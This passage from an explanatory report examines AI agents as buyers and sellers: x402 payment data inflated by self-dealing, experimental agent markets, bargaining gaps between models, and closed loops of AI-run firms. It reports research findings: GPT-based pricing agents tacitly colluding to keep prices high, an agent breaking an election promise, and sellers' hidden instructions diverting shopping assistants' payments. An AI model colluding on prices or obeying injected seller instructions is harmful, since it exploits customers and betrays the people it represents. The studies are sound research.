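The registry stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Reviewers can attach proof of payment but don't have to. Making proof compulsory would help only a little, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet, get the money back and attach a genuine receipt. Ling and colleagues point out that the facilitator even covers the network fee. A useful review has to come from a buyer independent of the seller, and neither the review nor the receipt can prove that independence.

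### Diagon, an experimental market

Reputation should work better where the market records every deal and nobody can invent a customer. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built such a market to test how its rules affect trade in cognitive work, such as editing documents and analysing data. Its 25 agents run on five inexpensive language models, with five agents on each. Each agent has one of five private skill packages, such as coding or data science, and all start with the same balance. The 234 tasks come from existing benchmarks, so the researchers can score the results.

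In each of 24 rounds, every agent receives tasks from its principal. The rules forbid it to do these tasks itself, so it has to hire another agent. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan. The client picks a bid, and the contractor does the work at its own expense. The client then inspects the result without seeing the benchmark score. It has to pay half the agreed price and decides how much of the other half to pay. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

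One contract covers a batch of similar jobs, and the client's principal rewards the work according to a formula:

reward = *B* × *m* × *c* / *s*

Here *B* is the number of jobs, *m* is a fixed markup of 5, *c* is what a standard model spends on one job, and *s* is its success rate. If the standard model spends $0.02 per job and succeeds half the time, ten jobs earn 10 × 5 × $0.02 / 0.5 = $2.00. Suppose the actual work costs $0.015 per job, and bidding, choosing and evaluating cost $0.30 per contract. Ten jobs then leave $1.55 for client and contractor to share, while a single job earns $0.20 but costs $0.315. Liu and colleagues tried contracts for one, five and ten jobs and found that single jobs were not viable.

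Trade between agents produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of compute) per completed task as a version of the market in which each agent did its own tasks, and 1.55 times as much per dollar of compute. Wealth was also more equal with trade, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 against 0.42, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same. Some of this gain comes from the market's design, in which skills are private and agents can't copy them, so an agent working alone lacks the right skill package for many of its tasks. Trade would bring smaller gains in a real economy where skills spread freely.

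Payment was the least reliable part of the process. Clients could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above 0 and below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Of the work that scored at least 0.5, 14% earned less than 95% of the agreed price. Contractors could absorb this underpayment. Even if all those clients had paid only the compulsory half, contractors would have lost 7% of their agreed pay on such work, which they could have recovered by bidding about 7.5% more.

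Nobody assigned the roles of client and contractor. Between rounds 6 and 24, agents on some models shifted toward doing more tasks than they posted, while agents on others shifted toward posting more than they did. Liu and colleagues call this spontaneous specialisation, but that may overstate it, because each agent has to post all the tasks it receives and can become mainly a client simply by winning few contracts. The evidence for lasting relationships is better. Agents hired those that had hired them far more often than the roughly 8% expected by chance. Clients with a record of paying in full also tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.438). Liu and colleagues conclude that the market gradually marginalises bad payers, but the correlation alone can't show whether paying in full made clients richer or being richer helped them pay in full.

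The researchers then changed one rule or instruction at a time. The largest effect came from telling agents which model their trading partners ran on. Agents began to favour their own model family, and trade between families fell sharply, but quality and wealth did not improve as expected. Removing three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, severely reduced both quality and wealth. Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the payment problems. Anyone who wants a better market for agents would therefore benefit from testing rules before adopting them, even seemingly harmless ones such as disclosure. But Diagon is one small market in which researchers supply all the final demand, and other models might behave differently.

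### OKX's marketplace

OKX opened a live version of such a market in beta on 30 June 2026, after a trial with 50 early service firms. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes an Agent Marketplace, where developers list agents with their services and prices, and a Task Marketplace, where agents post work for other agents to do. Each agent has a single identity that carries its reputation from job to job, and payment is in stablecoins. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), OKX is aiming at crypto developers and at solo entrepreneurs who want to automate parts of their businesses. An OKX executive predicts a trillion-dollar market within five years, though OKX has an interest in saying so.

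The Task Marketplace is meant for work like the tea-box order, but escrow, its most important part, may not have been ready at launch. The announcement quoted by The Block says that complex work settles through escrow, yet OKX's own page on its payment protocol marks escrow as "coming soon". *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* says the same of both escrow and dispute resolution. GenLayer, a launch partner, is to supply the dispute-resolution technology. Its co-founder, whom Ramesh cites, says the largest obstacles to adoption are finding services and resolving friction.

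Early trade was in much simpler things. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names two sellers. CertiK checks the security of a crypto wallet or token before an agent deals with it, and CoinAnk sells market data by the query. These are small, repeatable purchases that need no negotiation, unlike commissioned design work.

### How much agents really buy

x402 leaves public records, so researchers can measure payments even though they can't see who or what makes them. The headline numbers are impressive. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 1,500 payments on Base in mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

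Ling and colleagues reached almost the same total, 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, for the 280 days to 23 June 2026. When they traced the money, they found that in 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Payments within linked groups aren't evidence of independent buyers, but Ling and colleagues don't call them fake, because a company that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. Some of the remaining 15% may also be artificial.

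Dollar totals can mislead even more than payment counts. Bitquery found $2.59 billion moving through the same type of payment on five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of it came from a single contract that transfers money between blockchains and had nothing to do with agents. At the other extreme, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent each, about $57,000 in total, circulated among a few hundred wallets on the Polygon blockchain.

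| What the figure includes | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All payments of this type on five blockchains (Bitquery) | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| The same without the transfer contract | August 2026 | $317 million |
| All x402 payments through known facilitators on three blockchains (Hodge) | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| The same after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million |
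| x402 payments on Base that aren't provably circular (Ling and colleagues) | September 2025 to June 2026 | At most $20.3 million |
| Payments on Base from unlinked buyers to services in the catalogue | September 2025 to June 2026 | $0.19 million |

Other analysts who filter out circular payments get monthly totals of roughly $1 million to $2 million for the first half of 2026. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto reports $24 million in published claims, $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after removing such payments. CryptoSlate's adjusted series peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025, then fell by 77% to about $1.2 million. The peak came during a burst of speculation, and according to Hodge, much of the volume in late 2025 was consistent with people creating meme tokens, crypto assets that trade mainly on jokes and hype. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, is more optimistic,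 citing data in which the artificial share of activity fell from around 90% early on to the 20% range. The remaining activity can still include tests, since a few dollars of income may come from developers trying out their own services.

Even genuine purchases may not come from AI agents, because an ordinary script can also pay through x402. Hodge tried to separate the two with a generous test and a strict one. The generous test counts any payer that makes small payments of varying size. The strict test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in the ERC-8004 registry or payments to more than one seller. Of the $25.6 million, roughly $150,000 (0.6%) passes the strict test and $1.9 million (7.5%) passes the generous one. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026, so Andon Market's starting budget of $100,000 would cover at least nine months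 of their payments.

These tests probably miss some agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always buys the same service at the same price looks like a script, and purchases by card or through an ordinary account don't appear on a blockchain. But the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, because that would still be only about $0.5 million to $1.1 million a month.

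A few patterns suggest real commercial habits, though well-run scripts would produce them too. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, and that about 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the sellers active on Base in July earned anything in August, but nearly all of the 95 that took at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading. The number of payments can also grow rapidly without much growth in trade. On the XRP Ledger, another blockchain, payments passed 13 million in October, but CoinTurk's *XRPL'de agentic ödemeler 13 milyon işlemi aştı* (2026) gives their combined value as 6,982 XRP, the ledger's own currency, plus about $12,000 in a stablecoin.

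Purchases by one agent from another must add up to even less, because many of the sellers are ordinary data services that people set up, but nobody has measured these purchases separately. If agents were forming supply chains, sellers would spend some of their income on other sellers' services, and money would pass from wallet to wallet. Ling and colleagues looked for this pattern on Base and found that almost all payments go from buyers to separate central addresses, and that the forty largest sellers share almost no customers. Such chains may still exist, because a seller could be buying its inputs using a different wallet or a card. In the public record, though, a program typically pays a few cents for data or compute, and the seller doesn't use the money to buy anything from other agents.

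## How AI agents behave as buyers and sellers

The payments that agents make today are too simple to show how agents would choose between suppliers, bargain or set prices, so researchers have built small markets to test this. Most of these markets are simulated, but one used real goods. The experiments matter because producers rely on prices to learn what people want, and agents that choose or bargain badly could make prices misleading.

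### When mistakes cancel out

Hadfield and Koh's condition requires mistakes to be independent and average out to zero. The coffee assistants shared a bias, so they failed this condition and the roasters' sales became misleading. A shared bias can distort prices in the same way.

Suppose 10,000 people each have an agent that decides whether to buy them a jar of honey. The most they would pay for a jar ranges evenly from nothing to $10, and beekeepers supply 1,000 jars for every dollar of the price. If the agents make no mistakes, the price settles at $5, where 5,000 people want a jar and beekeepers supply 5,000.

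Now suppose each agent misjudges its user's valuation by $1 and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. At a price of $5, this only matters for the 2,000 people who value a jar at between $4 and $6, and agents make the wrong decision for about half of them. About 500 people get honey they wouldn't have bought at that price, and another 500 miss out on honey they would have bought. Demand is still about 5,000 jars, so the price stays at $5.

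If every agent guesses $1 too high instead, the price rises to $5.50 and beekeepers produce 5,500 jars. Agents again make 1,000 wrong decisions, but now they all go in the same direction. The last jar costs $5.50 to produce and is worth only $4.50 to its buyer. Beekeepers see prices and sales rise, just as they would if people had come to like honey more, and some may invest in more hives.

Mistakes average out in a larger market only if they are independent. With 10,000 people, random mistakes typically move demand by about 0.4%, and with a million people by about 0.04%. A shared bias of $1 raises the price by 50 cents in both cases.

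### Choosing between competing offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases in a simulated market they built mostly at Microsoft. AI assistants represent customers who want a meal or a building contractor, and other agents represent the businesses. A customer might want flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The meal is worth about twice its usual price to that customer if the restaurant offers all three, and nothing otherwise. The assistant searches a directory, asks the restaurants' agents about menus and amenities, and pays for one of the proposals it receives. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

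The assistants chose quite well when given the three best matches for each request, and those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but most of the commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities.

They were much worse at waiting for a better offer. Every model chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results mattered far less, and the leading models chose about equally often from each position.

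Taking the first acceptable offer weakens competition when offers differ, though it doesn't hurt the customer when they are equally good. Suppose one restaurant answers in a second and charges $14, and another answers in three seconds and charges $11 for the same meal. An assistant with this habit pays $14. The second restaurant would win the order by answering faster, but not by cutting its price to $10. Because all the models had this bias, it wouldn't average out across customers. Restaurants would spend money on faster replies, which customers hardly care about, and have little reason to offer cheaper food.

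When Bansal and colleagues increased the list of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which then reply first. Hadfield and Koh describe a related theoretical result by Liang, in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited number of possible partners for people. If a good match depends on enough characteristics, the stand-ins' small errors about each person add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

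Sellers can also create a shared bias on purpose. The researchers let some businesses advertise with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by assistants running on GPT-4o and two small open models. Sellers may not have to set out to deceive. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reports Affonso's finding that platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that together exploit shopping agents' biases.

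Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in this experiment, so the exact figures are out of date. Sonnet 4.5 already resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o, and newer models may well resist it better still. The preference for the first offer is more worrying because both models chose it every time in some tests. A marketplace might remove the advantage of speed by collecting proposals and showing them all at once. The experiment also used invented customers and businesses that didn't learn from earlier sales, whereas real restaurants would notice what won orders and adapt.

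### Strong and weak bargainers

When agents bargain, the price can also depend on which side has the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

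Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

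Opus got better prices both as a buyer and as a seller. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. In the mixed markets, participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

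Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap makes Haiku look worse than it was. It is more than twice the buyer's disadvantage on the same item, so it probably comes partly from differences in the goods sold. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be too high if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities.

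If the two effects are additive, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides raises the price by only 23 cents. Both the buyer and the seller would pay for a better model and get almost the same price as before. Prices change much more when only one side upgrades. If most shops had strong agents and most shoppers had weak ones, prices would rise across the market even if costs and tastes stayed the same.

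People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. If shoppers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to switch to a better one. But $2.50 is easy to overlook on a second-hand purchase from a colleague, and people might be more careful if an agent were buying them a car.

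Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for higher prices to begin with, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. A shopper with a weak agent therefore can't count on better instructions to make up for it.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and all the agents came from one developer. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the gap between its best and cheapest models may have changed. The experiment also shows that agents can misread the people they represent, as when one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

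### Sellers that avoid price wars

In Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, the AI shopkeeper often charged too little because customers could persuade it to lower its prices. AI sellers that compete with each other repeatedly tend to keep prices above the competitive level. Economists call this collusion, whether the sellers agree to it or learn not to undercut each other.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts how they had two programs set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a running estimate of how well each choice pays. If one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and then both raised their prices again. Researchers still disagree about what this shows. Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin,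 who suggest that such programs may stop experimenting too early. Lee also cites evidence from real markets, where Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Fish and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. By Lee's account, the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and their written plans suggested concern about price wars. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went.

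GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found the same sensitivity to instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices and profits were further from the monopoly level. Lee's own experiment covers four more recent models, each from a different developer: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. These are the developers' cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning as low as possible.

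Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. In each of 200 rounds, every seller sees the recent prices and sets a new one. Under competition the price would be 1.33, the point at which no seller could gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05, and each seller would earn about two and a half times as much as under competition. But at that price each seller would be strongly tempted to undercut the others. If one cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, while each rival's would fall to 0.08.

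Lee ran each kind of market 20 times. In the table, a profit score of 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Profit score | Markets near monopoly profit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 17 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 16 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 5 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 4 |
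| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 |

GPT's score was negative because its agents charged too much. In most of the markets, they drifted to prices even higher than a monopolist would charge and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition. Lee describes the agents' plans as rules for staying close to rivals' prices, with no calculation of profit.

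The opening prices are an example of shared error. Gemini was a seller 220 times across the experiment and opened at exactly 3.00 every time, while Claude always opened at exactly 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly level, and neither model had any information about demand when it chose them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price never came down, so customers paid far too much and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit.

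There is only weak evidence that variety among sellers protects customers. A market with one seller from each developer had low prices on average, but when Lee compared seven kinds of mixed market with single-model markets, none of the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The combination of Gemini and Claude was also the most profitable for sellers that Lee tried. Within mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep the price up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers.

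In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at other differences between sellers. Most of their tests used a fairly small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated the main ones with GPT-5-mini. "Patient" sellers are instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" sellers optimise only for the current round.

| The two sellers | Price compared with competition, DeepSeek-based model | Price compared with competition, GPT-5-mini |
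|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% higher | 57% higher |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% higher | 36% higher |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 7% higher | 42% higher |
| Both short-sighted | About the same | 29% lower |

Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models, but helped customers much less with GPT-5-mini. Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, which fits the DeepSeek results better than it fits a 42% markup. A difference in model size didn't help customers at all. When a larger DeepSeek-based model competed with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level.

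More competitors may reduce markups. With the DeepSeek-based model, the markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in Lee's all-Claude markets, which also had four sellers, the average price was more than 40% above the competitive level. A regulator who relied on a minimum number of sellers would therefore need to know which models the sellers were using.

How a company sets up its pricing agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms eventually bring prices close to cost there. Language models kept prices high when they were given the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When they were given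 only a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell almost to cost.

Bichler and colleagues also changed parts of the set-up one at a time, in a market with less intense competition. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's price or replaced the full history with a summary. They ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The direction makes sense, since a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't easily match an increase or punish a cut. Keppo and colleagues found the same with sellers that had unequal access to data.

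A company may want a language-model agent to set its prices even if it doesn't expect to collude with rivals. Agents working from summaries earned 71–72% of total profits against four conventional algorithms over 2,000 rounds, because they adapted faster and undercut their rivals more often. Customers benefit at first, but if the rivals then adopt language models too, prices could rise or fall, depending on what the agents can see. However, one conventional algorithm took 71% of the profits against a language model by using its rival's prices to stay just below them.

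Telling agents not to collude gives mixed results. With GPT-5-mini, the instruction moved patient sellers from charging 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Garra also got prices close to the competitive level with a simulated penalty, and lower still by adding a seller that priced at random. The agents in Lee's experiment couldn't communicate, which makes competition law hard to apply because it generally depends on finding an agreement.

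In Lee's market, collusion also makes sales a misleading measure of demand. About 2% of customers buy nothing at the competitive price of 1.33, compared with 24% at the monopoly price of 2.05. The customers who drop out at the higher price would still pay more than the product costs to make. A supplier further up the chain would see orders fall and might conclude that people no longer wanted the product. High margins are still a useful signal because they attract new sellers who undercut the existing ones, but this only works if entry is easy and the newcomer's agent doesn't settle into the same high price.

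Collusion was probably not peculiar to GPT-4, since models from several developers behaved similarly in later experiments. These experiments don't give a reliable estimate of its size, because the results ranged from almost nothing to nearly the full monopoly profit. Most of them also used small or cheap models, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would set prices.

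### Trade without economic instructions

In all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to buy, sell or make a profit. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether agents would start to trade without such instructions. Its 24 simulated worlds each had six identical agents, built on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and ran for up to 25 days.

Each agent started with 38 units of "energy". It lost 3 units a day plus a small amount whenever it called its language model, and it left the experiment when its energy ran out. Three cybersecurity puzzles became available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to agents that solved them. The agents could send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader. In some worlds the leader decided who could work on the puzzles, while in others the leader had only a title and the system assigned the work at random.

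In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents gave each other energy 86 times, for a total of about 135 units, or a seventh of what they earned from puzzles. Many of these transfers saved an agent from running out the next day, and some were loans that the borrower repaid. Two worlds had no transfers. Access to work and energy became more unequal when the leader controlled the puzzles. Agents also began to trade votes for work. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle for its support, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

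Zhang and Shang didn't tell the agents to do any of this, but they did provide most of what an economy needs: a currency every agent had to have, a shortage of paid work, a reliable check on whether the work was correct, and a ready-made payment tool. The models' training data presumably also described loans and election promises, so this isn't evidence that agents would invent such things from scratch. The agents had no goods to price. They exchanged gifts, loans and promises of work, so their dealings don't show whether prices would reflect what anyone wanted.

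Zhang and Shang also ran a world without puzzles, where agents talked and voted but never gave each other energy. They conclude that such transfers required productive work in their set-up. But they ran only one such world, and its agents all dropped out with energy left over because they reached a separate limit on calls to their language model. They may have made no transfers because nobody was short of energy.

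A comparison of two groups of four worlds is more convincing. When running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers fell from 41 to one, but agents kept competing for the puzzles and promising each other access to them. When energy still mattered, removing the instruction to survive made little difference to the help agents gave each other. The scarcity created by the rules seems to have influenced the agents more than the wording of their instructions.

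Trading moved energy between agents but couldn't create any. Without the puzzles, each agent would have used up its initial 38 units by the thirteenth day, even if it never called its language model. All further income came from work that Zhang and Shang chose and paid for, so they were the only outside customers in these economies.

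## Can AI-run enterprises sustain one another without human customers

Zhang and Shang's agents didn't earn enough energy to meet their charges, even with income from the puzzles. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, they earned 944 units, while the daily charge and the calls to their language models came to about 3,840 at full rates. Starting balances covered most of the difference, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. These figures mostly reflect how high the researchers set the charges, so they don't show that AI agents always need outside customers. In principle, a closed loop of enterprises that supply all of one another's inputs could carry on without them.

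### The battery maker and the mining robots

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines an economy in which companies produce only for other companies. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI, all of which may be good for profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm takes over the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials instead of cars for people like the mother. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow very large, but Alexander thinks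 it would be pointless.

Graeme, an early commenter, objected that nobody can replace the consumer. Another commenter, MugaSofer, answered that other sectors would consume the output, much as they do now. Other sectors do consume truck batteries today, but the trucks carry ore that ends up in things people buy, so the demand for batteries is derived demand and would shrink if people bought less. A closed loop of AI-run enterprises has no final demand, so something else has to keep it going.

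Alexander's smallest example has two companies, one that buys steel to make mining robots and one that buys mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if that is cheap enough. They could keep supplying each other forever, even though nobody else wants steel or robots.

Alexander then argues against his own example. When companies first appear, only people can buy from them. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company serves human demand directly or indirectly. A rich person could fund a group of companies that sell only to each other, but would have no reason to. Similarly, companies can invest in each other, but the first investment came from a person. People therefore remain the "stockholders of last resort", though Alexander adds "is this right?" in brackets.

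He allows for exceptions. A loop could form by accident if each company in a chain of a hundred served the next slightly badly, until the last did almost nothing for people. Or people might deliberately create entities with preferences and money of their own. He doesn't expect the future to look like this, mainly because he thinks a superintelligent AI would change everything before such an economy had time to develop.

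A loop of AI-run enterprises could fail if they cannot replace what they use up, if nobody is willing to finance them, or if they start successfully but later stop.

### How much steel a robot can cost

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, can check whether a loop can replace what it uses up. It lists how much of each product goes into making every other product. HET Website's *The Closed Leontief System* traces this approach to Leontief and two others, including the mathematician John von Neumann.

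Suppose it takes 4 tonnes of steel to build a robot, and the robot produces 10 tonnes before it wears out. That is enough for 2.5 new robots, so 100 robots become 250, then 625. If a robot takes 12 tonnes to build, the 10 tonnes it produces are enough for only five sixths of a new one, so 100 robots become 83, then 69, and after ten generations only 16 are left. If it takes exactly 10 tonnes, the number of robots stays the same.

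Prices lead to the same answer. If a robot takes 4 tonnes of steel to build, its maker has to charge at least 4 tonnes, and the steel company can afford up to 10. Any price in between leaves both companies with a profit. If a robot takes 12 tonnes, no price works, because the maker has to charge at least 12 and the steel company can't afford more than 10.

For a loop with many products, let *A* be a matrix whose entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the amount of product *i* used up in making one unit of product *j*. If the enterprises produce amounts *x*, they use up *Ax* and have *x* − *Ax* left. The loop can grow if some *x* leaves a surplus of every product. HET Website gives a test for this that Hawkins and Simon published in 1949. It requires all the leading principal minors of *I* − *A* (the determinants of the square blocks in its top left corner) to be positive, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the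 example, a tonne of steel uses up a tenth of a robot and a robot uses up 4 tonnes of steel. The minors are 1 and 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, so the loop passes. At 12 tonnes per robot, the second minor is −0.2 and the loop fails.

An equivalent condition is that the largest eigenvalue of *A* is less than 1. This eigenvalue determines whether the inputs needed for a product shrink or grow as we trace them back through the loop. Producing a tonne of steel wears out a tenth of a robot, which took 0.4 tonnes of steel to build. Producing those 0.4 tonnes took another 0.16 tonnes, then 0.064, and so on. In total, the loop must produce 1.67 tonnes for every tonne that leaves it. If each robot took 12 tonnes of steel to build, the series would instead be 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, growing without limit. The eigenvalue is 0.63 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

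Von Neumann's model, described in QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, uses separate matrices for inputs and outputs, so one activity can yield several products, such as steel and a half-worn robot. The model gives the fastest rate at which all the enterprises can keep growing together. In the simple example, they can grow by a factor of 2.5 over each robot's lifetime.

Now suppose the steel company has to buy electricity from people and pays for it in steel.

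| Steel to build a robot | Steel paid for electricity, per tonne produced | Left from 10 tonnes after replacing the robot | New robots per old robot, if the loop reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | None | 6 tonnes | 2.5 |
| 12 tonnes | None | 2 tonnes short | 0.83 |
| 4 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 1.75 |
| 4 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | None | 1 |

At a price of 0.3, the electricity for 10 tonnes costs 3 tonnes, and the loop still grows, but more slowly. At 0.6 it stops growing, and at any higher price it shrinks. The loop is also no longer closed, because it now depends on the people who sell the electricity wanting steel, or being able to sell it to someone who does. Electricity is a realistic example, since shortages of power and chips already limit how fast AI can expand.

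A closed loop of AI-run enterprises would need thousands of products, and if even one came from outside, the enterprises would have to sell something to outsiders to pay for it. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* predicts that AI systems and robots will eventually be able to replace both mental and physical work, and to accumulate "without bounds". If this is right, a closed loop is physically possible, but no group of AI-run enterprises is close to one in 2026. Andon Market depends on people to staff the shop and buy its goods, and sellers of automated services rarely seem to spend their income on other agents' services. Linked crypto wallets that circulate money among themselves don't form a closed loop either, because they don't produce one another's inputs.

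### Who would pay for a loop

A loop that could grow still needs someone to finance its first robots and reinvest its surplus. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, shows why investors might not. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts for 10 owners, who each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines then take over both jobs. The workers now have no income, and the owners still want only 200 items in total, although the machines could produce 10,000. No one builds more machines because the extra output would have no buyers.

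In a numerical version, Imas assumes that workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners 20%. When workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, output drops by almost half even though prices fall by 30%, because most people no longer have the income to buy what the economy could produce. This version leaves out investment, which is what a growing loop would consist of. With investment included, owners would have to invest more than half of all output to prevent a fall, and Imas thinks they wouldn't find enough profitable projects. He still considers a collapse unlikely, because rich people keep finding new things to want, some work will remain for people, and governments would probably step in.

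In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand. In his model, machines that produce only for machines can form a well-functioning economy. Both people and machines use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, and both supply labour. We normally call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment, but the model doesn't depend on this distinction.

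These two arguments are compatible because they assume different things about who controls the surplus. In Imas's argument, the owners are people who have all the fish they want. In Korinek's machine economy, the machines control the surplus and use it to make more machines. In the steel example, the outcome depends on what happens to the 6 tonnes left over from each robot. An owner who wants a yacht will try to sell the steel, and will stop making robots if nobody buys it. An enterprise that reinvests whatever it earns will use the steel to build another one and a half robots.

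Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, distinguish between machines that can reproduce themselves and machines that can pay for it. They use "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings out of income from capital and AI are enough to finance further automation, with no need for workers' savings. The surplus is

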